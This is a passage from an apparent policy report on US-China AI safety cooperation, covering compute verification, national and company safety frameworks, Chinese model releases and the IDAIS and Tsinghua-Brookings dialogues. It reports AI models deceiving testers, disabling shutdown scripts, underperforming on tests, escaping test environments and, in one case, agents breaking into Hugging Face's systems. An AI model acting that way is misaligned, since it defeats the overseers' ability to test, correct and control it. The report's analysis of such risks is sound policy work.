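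Baker and colleagues still list building such a facility as an unsolved task. Programs written for Nvidia's chips don't run unchanged on Huawei's, so a developer might have to rewrite its code for hardware that the inspectors trusted. Sending weights abroad could also require an export licence, so each country would probably want its own models checked on its own soil. The developer would still have to trust that its guards had found every way to smuggle data out.

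Zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical proofs that anyone can check without seeing the data behind a claim, would in principle make the sealed facility unnecessary. A developer could prove that weights matching its earlier commitment came from the declared training, or achieved the declared score on a test. But Shavit judged in 2023 that such proofs were far too slow for the largest training runs. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada needed almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one input correctly, which the model itself does in about a second or less. Even a fast proof would cover only one model, and the developer could be training another in secret.

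### Inspections and interviews

People who work on a secret project can reveal it without any new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Three of the six verification layers described by Baker and colleagues rely on such people or on spying: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence are probably the best way to find secret projects. His model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to informants and their families. To check declared companies, he prefers AI systems that read their code and report only possible violations, though inspectors would need to be sure that the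 systems saw all the code.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined, already lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member can't refuse. No country has made such a demand, perhaps because it would amount to a public accusation.

All these methods are weak because they depend on insiders being willing to report what they know. A government could give a secret project to a small, carefully vetted team, and an engineer in either country who told a foreign inspector about it might go to prison for spying. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

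### What is feasible now, and what will take longer

Baker and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programmes and other methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect determined states could get round methods that rely on chips, sensors and network devices until much more research is done. Close measurement might require states to make and install millions of sensors, one for every chip. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of these solutions are still only proposals.

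Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about chips that inspectors already know about. As a last resort, the inspectors can cut off the power. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Scher remains unsure how easily countries could verify a ban on research and considers secret data centres the hardest challenge.

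*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, is the most optimistic. It finds that countries could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. Others would need special monitoring devices in data centres and a shared, mutually verified data centre like the one Shavit proposed. It is much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons, because no military wants a rival to examine its equipment. For the same reason, it would be hard to check Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

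Much of this literature is about halting or limiting AI development, which requires proof that nobody is training a forbidden model anywhere. Safety cooperation requires less proof. For the parallel tests described earlier, the Chinese institute would only have to show that a particular model got a particular score. It could do so on a few computers in a sealed room, without anyone having to search for hidden data centres. It makes sense to start with claims of this kind.

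### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors, but did not call for a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes their warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control that pace today.

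The signatories' request depends on verification because a company that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. Fortune (2026) points out that any slowdown would need a way to confirm that it was happening and to bind every company at once, and adds that many people believe a pause would give China the advantage. That belief is easier to answer if Americans can see whether Chinese laboratories have slowed down too.

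Automated research is among the hardest things to verify because it can run on relatively few chips and needs no large training run until someone tests the results at full scale. The tools that work best on large data centres could delay that last stage, but they would miss much of the earlier research.

### Chinese views and Chinese work

Chinese officials have reacted with suspicion to one of the methods, location tracking in chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The regulator's concern is understandable, because a chip that reports its location to an American server also gives the American government information about Chinese data centres. American officials would presumably object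 just as strongly to Chinese monitoring devices in American data centres.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple device, publish its design, scan each unit before installing it and take some apart at random. Engineers from the two countries could design it together without discussing any AI model.

Chinese scientists have been more open to verification than the regulator was to location checks. Several joined the call for verification research at a 2024 meeting in Venice, and the Singapore Consensus, which Chinese researchers helped to write, treats hardware-based checks as an area of mutual interest. Huawei has developed a form of Confidential Computing for its AI chips, ordinarily to protect customers' data, but inspectors might one day use it too. None of the four main papers discussed here has an author at a Chinese institution, so their assumptions about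 what Beijing would accept are largely untested.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union settled a similar dispute by trying out their instruments on each other's territory. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 neither had ratified the treaty, and they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, but estimates from distant earthquake sensors varied with the local rock.

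In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their equipment to a nuclear test in Nevada. The next month American scientists took theirs to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Americans favoured measuring the explosion with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Neither side had to show the other how its bomb worked. The two governments signed new verification rules for their nuclear testing treaty in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

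The comparison with AI has limits. The scientists in 1988 had to measure only one number, and neither country could have hidden a large nuclear explosion, because it shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. A training run in a secret data centre, however, might leave no trace outsiders could detect.

American and Chinese researchers could test inspection methods on a small model trained on public data with public code, keeping a full record of the training run. One team would secretly falsify 10 of the record's 1,000 pieces, and the other would try to find them in a sealed facility that both had helped to build. The teams could then swap roles. Neither country would put a valuable model at risk, and both would learn how often inspectors miss a false piece and whether anyone can get the weights out of the facility.

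## Can both sides follow the same safety practices without working together?

American and Chinese developers can adopt the same safety practices at home by reading each other's published documents. This narrow form of coordination needs no joint project, access to models or export licence. By late 2026, official and industry documents in both countries covered many of the same dangers. They differed more on what a developer must do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

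### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing its models for dangers and responding to the results. It usually covers a few severe risks and gives a threshold for each, along with the tests that show whether a model has reached it and the steps the developer will take if it has.

OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 edition sets thresholds for three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could give a beginner meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's staff test for this, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide what to do. They may release a model rated High only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model rated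 "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

Two companies could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model's help was "meaningful". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine developers, criticises American frameworks for rarely setting numerical thresholds, which leaves outsiders unable to tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

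### Company commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them. Each company could choose which risks to cover and set its own thresholds, so even a weak framework would have met the first promise.

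Z.ai had still not published a safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and neither had Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it calls compliance elsewhere patchy too. For example, the French company Mistral also signed the commitments but has no framework.

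In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body with close ties to CAICT. Their promises included setting up safety teams and testing their models for weaknesses. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, saw in this "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). But the promises are general and don't include thresholds at which a company would hold a model back.

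The organisers restated the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on severe risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from that round. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

The closest Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks that nobody should accept. A developer may release a model below the yellow line and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should add safeguards and restrict the release, and above the red line it should suspend development or deployment.

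The laboratory used the framework to test about 20 Chinese and Western models. None crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had reached the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, said the findings were much like those of Western laboratories. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The framework also doesn't bind Moonshot, Z.ai or any other developer that hasn't adopted it.

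### China's national framework

China's national counterpart covers the whole industry. On 14 September 2026, the standards committee TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework sorts risks into those inside the technology, those from its use, and wider effects on society. It has separate guidelines for people who develop, deploy, run and use AI.

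The framework is not law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first version as a "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for more detailed rules. TC260 also writes China's national AI safety standards. After the first version came out, it published a plan for the standards it would draft to implement the framework. In March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety standards under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

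TC260 has described loss of control more concretely with each version. In 2024 it wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that copied itself and sought power. In 2025 it added that such a system might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of this behaviour as a defect of existing models, which may deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It describes reported cases of models disabling a script meant to shut them down, deliberately doing worse on a test, or breaking out of a test environment into real computer systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control.

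Chinese institutions don't all give the same priority to the risk of losing control of very advanced AI. In a late 2025 report, CAICT ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A few months later, CAICT added loss of control and deception to its safety benchmark.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | China's national framework (2026) |
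| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who follows it | OpenAI | Any developer that chooses to | Guidance for the whole industry |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI also studies self-copying and evasion of safeguards | Lines for uncontrolled AI research, self-copying and scheming | Deceiving testers, resisting shutdown and self-improvement are listed risks. AI must stay under human control |
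| Biological risk | Thresholds based on how much a model helps someone make a weapon | Yellow and red lines | The 2024 and 2025 versions warn that AI could spread knowledge of biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyber risk | Thresholds based on how far a model can automate attacks | Yellow and red lines | Easier attacks, outdated defences and agents that attack without being told to are listed risks |
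| Response | Safeguards before release, or during development for the highest level | More safeguards, then suspension | Measures depend on a risk grade, based on use, intelligence and scale |

Cyber risk seems the most promising area for matching practices, because each government worries about the other country's models. According to The Straits Times, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. American and British testers have measured the hacking abilities of Chinese models for the same reason. Also in September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI with biology, but American developers have published more about what a dangerous result would look like.

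The two sides also use "safety" for different things. TC260 considers it a safety failure if a model can be made to produce illegal information, which in China includes much political speech. CAISI marked Kimi K2 Thinking down for repeating Communist Party talking points. A change that raises a Chinese model's score on one country's test could therefore lower its score on the other's. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and is sceptical of Beijing's motives, argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. This objection is strong for tests of political content but much weaker for tests of whether a model resists shutdown, since the Party has no reason to want a model that does.

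### What Chinese developers did in 2026

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot took steps in 2026 that resemble what an American framework would require. But Z.ai had not published a framework of its own by June, and the Future of Life Institute did not grade Moonshot.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a service on 14 August but held back the weights. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company said the model had become better at finding software flaws than planned and needed stronger protection before their release. Z.ai reports that its score on ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into attacks, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, the new model scored 84.5, just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8.

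Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, after what it called two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. The article also lists the protections Z.ai added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks.

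Of these protections, only the refusals come with the downloaded weights. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That might make a large cloud company more careful, but a criminal group would ignore it.

The delay was still useful because it gave Z.ai time to test the model before the release became irreversible. Z.ai has not said which test result would have made it withhold the weights permanently. If it had published a threshold before it knew the results, outsiders could have checked the results against it.

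Z.ai also has a reasonable argument for releasing the weights, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, and a model that refuses every request about hacking is of little help to them. After OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because the more restricted American models had proved less useful.

Moonshot instead tried to limit the model's knowledge by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking.

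That may be close to the most that filtering can do against hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and lose little that most users want, but a model that learns how software works will also learn a good deal about how to break it. Filtering has one advantage over Z.ai's screening, because its effect is in the weights. Moonshot published those weights on 4 November, so outside researchers can test how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing skill.

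### How practices spread without contact

Chinese and American institutions already borrow from each other's published work. ChinAI found that a 2025 report on AI safety by CAICT and its partners cited German research on jailbreaks, an American index of AI progress, and an international security project's list of common weaknesses in language models. TC260 credits its examples of models resisting shutdown to industry reports, and American researchers had published such experiments the year before. Concordia AI translates and summarises Chinese policy for foreign readers, so American developers can easily find out what TC260 recommends.

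Copying works best for methods that anyone can try out. A laboratory in Hangzhou can read how OpenAI tests for biological risk, run a similar test and see whether the results make sense. It can't copy how OpenAI decides whether a score is too high, because OpenAI publishes little about that.

International standards bodies offer a more formal route. The main one for AI is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in which national bodies from the United States and China vote. In 2023 the two organisations published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage AI. To comply, a company has to assess its risks, assign responsibility for them and review the results regularly. An outside auditor can certify that it does. China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024. American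 and Chinese companies can therefore follow the same procedures without dealing with each other, though the standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be.

Zhou Bowen went further at the first meeting of his TC260 working group, where he proposed exploring mutual recognition, according to Concordia AI. Under mutual recognition, countries accept the results of each other's safety evaluations, as many do for electrical goods. This would save developers from repeating tests, but each government would have to trust the other's testers, and neither seems close to that.

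Critics in the West charge that China uses standards bodies for national advantage. In the main example, given by Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors got standards adopted through a UN agency and then used trade rules to impose them on foreign companies. Critics can also point to Framework 3.0, in which TC260 lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI and calls for the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization to help align technical standards between countries. An American delegate could fairly ask whether a TC260 proposal was meant to address safety or export controls on chips.

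At ISO, at least, the voting rules make it difficult for China to capture the standards process. A draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. China would therefore need broad support from other countries to pass a standard that served only its own companies. American companies also send staff to these committees to protect their interests, which is one reason committees negotiate drafts at such length. Concern about capture is a good reason to read drafts carefully and keep political content out of them, but American experts would make capture more likely by staying away.

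### Promises and conduct

A published commitment is weak evidence of what a company does. The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and has to assume their official reports are truthful, so it can't easily tell a careless company from a secretive one. It graded Anthropic's safety framework B-, OpenAI's C+, Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's D-, and DeepSeek's F. A Chinese company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would also have received a low grade. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Z.ai and Moonshot took the steps described above.

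In China, signing safety commitments has been a particularly poor predictor of what developers do. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but didn't publish the framework it had promised. It did delay GLM-5.3 for safety reasons that no published rule required it to consider. DeepSeek dropped out of the AIIA commitments and later paid Concordia AI for an independent risk assessment. State testers have also fallen short of their plans. CAICT's 2024 benchmark covered power-seeking by models, but the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucination and coding models.

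According to the Future of Life Institute, the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic once committed to such a pause but now promises only to consider one, depending partly on what its competitors do. The companies fear falling behind if they stop alone, but one of the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

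These conditional promises make it more important for Chinese developers to publish their own thresholds. If an American company will hold back a dangerous model only when its rivals do the same, it needs to know what Moonshot and Z.ai would do with a similar model. It currently has little evidence beyond a two-week delay and a filtered training set. Chinese developers can see from the American frameworks that the promise to stop now depends on what they do.

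Outside checks can help hold developers to their safety promises. Chinese standards already allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments and envisage outside researchers auditing open models, The Straits Times reported. Researchers in either country can also download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro and test Z.ai's and Moonshot's claims about them.

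## What have the unofficial dialogues produced?

American and Chinese experts kept meeting to discuss AI during the two years when their governments held no official talks on it. Scientists from both countries have signed five international statements on severe AI risks since 2023, and a separate group of security scholars has been working on definitions and crisis scenarios since 2019. Their recommendations are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that either government acted because of them.

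### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, an organisation that takes no money from corporate AI labs, now runs the series.

| Meeting | Date | Hosts and partners | Main subject |
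| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Severe risks in general |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Enforcement and emergencies |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and loss of control |
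| London | April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Nineteen people signed the first statement, four of them from Chinese organisations. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for red lines. If an AI system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy.

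The signers did not say where the red lines should be. Their demand also fits badly with open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

The Beijing meeting supplied the lines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined the signers, as did the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the head of research at ByteDance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

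- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system may be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes building new systems as capable as itself or more so.
- Power seeking: no system may "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system may "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Nor may it breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
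- Cyberattacks: no system may be capable of carrying out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system may be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system can do, so a laboratory could discover a breach in a test before anyone came to harm. The line on power seeking limits a system's behavior, which is harder to check in advance. Words such as "unduly" and "serious" also leave much room for argument. The signers seem to have known this, because they called for ways to make the lines testable before any system was likely to cross them. They put the burden of proof on developers and wanted access to world markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

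In Venice, the participants turned to enforcement and made three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The new signers included former Irish president Mary Robinson, Zhipu chief scientist Tang Jie, and Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman.

The first proposal was for emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to a disaster. They would also agree on tripwires, which are warning signs that oblige everyone to act.

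The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, would require developers to prove more about the safety of more capable models. A model below an early-warning threshold, the level at which it might be approaching a red line, would need only limited testing. Above the threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case before deploying the model. The signers defined this as a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe, as engineers provide in other dangerous industries. Independent auditors would examine the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release. This standard would be very hard to meet, and the signers acknowledged that the science needed to control such systems did not exist yet.

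The third proposal was for international funds to pay for independent research on safety and verification. The resulting verification methods would first let a government check its own developers' claims, and might later let governments check one another's.

The Shanghai statement had 32 signers, 15 of them based in China. Two came from the state think tank CAICT. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, summarises three demands: developers should have to test and monitor advanced models before and after release; countries should agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards; and researchers should work on systems that are safe by design.

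Earlier groups had treated AI systems that escape human control as a future danger. The main change in the Shanghai statement was its claim that some existing systems had already shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* presents this as a sign of greater urgency, but Concordia is hardly a neutral observer because its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

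The London meeting addressed a different danger, the use of AI by criminals and terrorists. The signers predicted that within a year groups with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of a state. They said the United States and China had "a particular responsibility for coordination", according to the text published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026).

The signers' requests were also more practical than before. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, and to write this into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. They wanted trusted defenders to get early access to new models so that defenders could repair software before attackers exploited it. For open-weight models, they recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.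 They did not use the phrase "red lines" or ask for a new international body.

### The dialogue between Tsinghua and Brookings

The China–US Dialogue on AI and International Security is the longest-running series with published results. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Brookings have held it since October 2019. It deals more with military issues and crises than IDAIS does, and its participants don't issue a joint list of demands after each round. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, when CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

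Much of the work is about terminology. The two sides have published an interim report, and each has published three reports on AI terms. Each side can now see where the other's definitions differ, though they have not agreed on a single glossary. This is useful for terms like "loss of control", which many AI scientists use for a system that resists its operators, but which a military officer might use for a drone that has lost its radio link. A government that received such a warning from its rival would need to know which of these had happened.

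The 13th round took place in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, with more than 30 participants. Da Wei, who directs CISS, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, spoke. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), the participants focused on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. They used specific cases to discuss what each kind of risk would require, and revisited the terms for loss of control. CISS did not publish the tiers.

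The group then ran two scenario exercises, one on threats to national security from non-state actors and the other on AI systems that behave inconsistently. In such exercises, the organisers describe an invented event and ask each side how it would react. Suppose an AI agent belonging to a Chinese shipping company starts probing the computers of an American port. The Chinese team may assume the company made a mistake, while the American team suspects a state attack. Each team learns what evidence would change the other's mind, and neither has to reveal anything about a real model or port.

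The 14th round followed in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, with more than 40 participants. CISS (2026) reports that they again discussed loss of control, risk tiers and misuse by non-state actors. Three months after Dubai, the two sides were still working on the definition of "loss of control". The term may be hard to define, or progress may have been slow, but outsiders cannot tell which.

### Other series

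The Carnegie Endowment also brings American and Chinese experts together. Scott Singer, who co-directs its China AI programme, convenes Track 2 dialogues. In July 2025 Carnegie, Concordia AI, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The participants came from companies, universities and think tanks in Asia, Europe and the Americas. The organisers have disclosed the subject and the kinds of people who came, but not what anyone proposed.

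CISS's talks with Europeans produced a clearer result. It held four rounds in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. Participants first classified the dangers of AI in weapons and in software that advises commanders, then worked through scenarios, and finally suggested confidence-building measures, which are steps that make an accidental war less likely. CISS's report on the series (2026) acknowledges that the Chinese and European participants had different priorities. It also publishes their conclusions, which makes the series easier to judge than Carnegie's workshop.

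### How a meeting works

None of these meetings requires access to a model. Participants discuss published experiments, proposed rules and hypothetical scenarios, so US export law has little bearing on what they say. An IDAIS meeting lasts two to four days and brings together computer scientists, governance specialists and a few people from companies. CISS and Brookings invite more people who work in security policy.

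The dialogues differ in what they keep confidential. Carnegie and its partners used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A retired general can then suggest a concession without being publicly named as its source. IDAIS publishes its statements and the names of the signers but no record of the discussion, so readers can see that Yao and Russell signed the same text but not which sentences either of them argued against.

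The scientists and governance experts drafted and signed their statement during the three-day meeting in London. People sign as individuals, so a signature from someone at Anthropic or Zhipu doesn't commit the company. Every signatory must accept the whole text, which probably explains some of the vaguer wording in the red lines.

The English and Chinese versions of the statements don't always match. The English version of the London statement ends with a warning that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The signers ask states to commit to preventing attacks, but only the Chinese version says to prevent them together. "Global public good", the central idea of the Venice statement, had appeared in the 2023 Chinese text as something closer to "the common interest of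 the world". None of these differences has caused a dispute so far, but they are a good reason for the work CISS and Brookings do on definitions.

The results reach officials through meetings with the scientists. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that in Beijing the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.ai. In Venice they presented their statement to a group of policymakers, and in Shanghai they again met senior Chinese officials. The organisers describe no comparable meeting with senior American officials at any of the first four dialogues.

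Participants also write for the people who will conduct official talks. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, published an article on the coming government dialogue to try to shape its agenda. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, her colleague Dong says scientists from both countries should determine which abilities need testing and how independent checks could work without exposing weights or trade secrets.

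### Tracing ideas into official texts

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, names the Ditchley and Beijing statements among those that have "informed" later official negotiations (*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The dates give this claim only limited support. The scientists released the Ditchley statement on 31 October 2023, and governments published the Bletchley Declaration the next day, so they must have already settled nearly all of its wording. The official Geneva talks took place two months after the Beijing dialogue, but Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold them, so the scientists may have influenced what the envoys discussed but can't have been the reason they met.

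The red lines have been taken up more widely than the dialogues' other results. The World Economic Forum (2025) referred to the Beijing statement when it proposed limits on how AI systems may behave. That is a documented link, though the forum is not a government. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework with red lines for several of the same dangers, including self-replication, deception and cyberattacks. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement.

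The order of events makes it unclear who influenced whom. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed yellow warning lines below the red ones in July 2024, two months before the scientists in Venice adopted early-warning thresholds, which are much the same thing. The laboratory may have taken the red lines from the Beijing dialogue, and the scientists in Venice may have taken the warning lines from the laboratory. Or both groups may have borrowed from American companies, which were already using thresholds in their safety frameworks.

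Mutual recognition is another idea that appeared in a dialogue before it appeared in a Chinese document. In Venice the signers asked states to work towards recognising each other's safety frameworks. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025) includes, according to Concordia AI's summary, platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. Zhou, who had attended the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, proposed exploring mutual recognition at TC260 in 2026.

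The people involved overlap, but nothing public shows that the drafters took the idea of mutual recognition from Venice. Trade officials have used it for decades, so the idea could have come from them. The action plan came out on 26 July, one day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, which was too soon for the drafters to have put together its 13 proposals in response to the scientists' statement.

Chinese leaders have also heard about loss of control from other people. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese engineer who had signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and in July warned publicly that AI might improve itself beyond human control. A year later Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", in a speech that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. Many different advisers could have suggested that phrase.

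At first glance, the London statement seems to have had a faster effect. In April 2026 the scientists warned about non-state actors and singled out the United States and China, and in May Bessent went to Beijing wanting to keep powerful models from non-state actors. In July the chair of China's World AI Conference warned of advanced AI's threats to critical infrastructure, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

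But a simpler explanation for all three is that the scientists and the politicians were probably reacting to the same news. Anthropic's Mythos and other new models had begun to find software flaws that experts had missed for decades. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) cites those discoveries as a reason for the two presidents to discuss AI, after earlier dialogues had failed.

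Sometimes official agreements clearly influence the unofficial dialogues. When the participants in Dubai took up AI and nuclear weapons, they built on the leaders' 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

IDAIS's best-documented link to a government is with a third country, Singapore. Lam Kwok-Yan, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and an official from its technology regulator signed in Venice. Singapore went on to organise the conferences behind the Singapore Consensus. Yao, Russell and several other members of the steering committee for the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) had signed IDAIS statements. Singapore's government thus gave people from IDAIS a bigger platform and official support, but this does not show whether Washington or Beijing pays attention to the result.

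### Objections and replies

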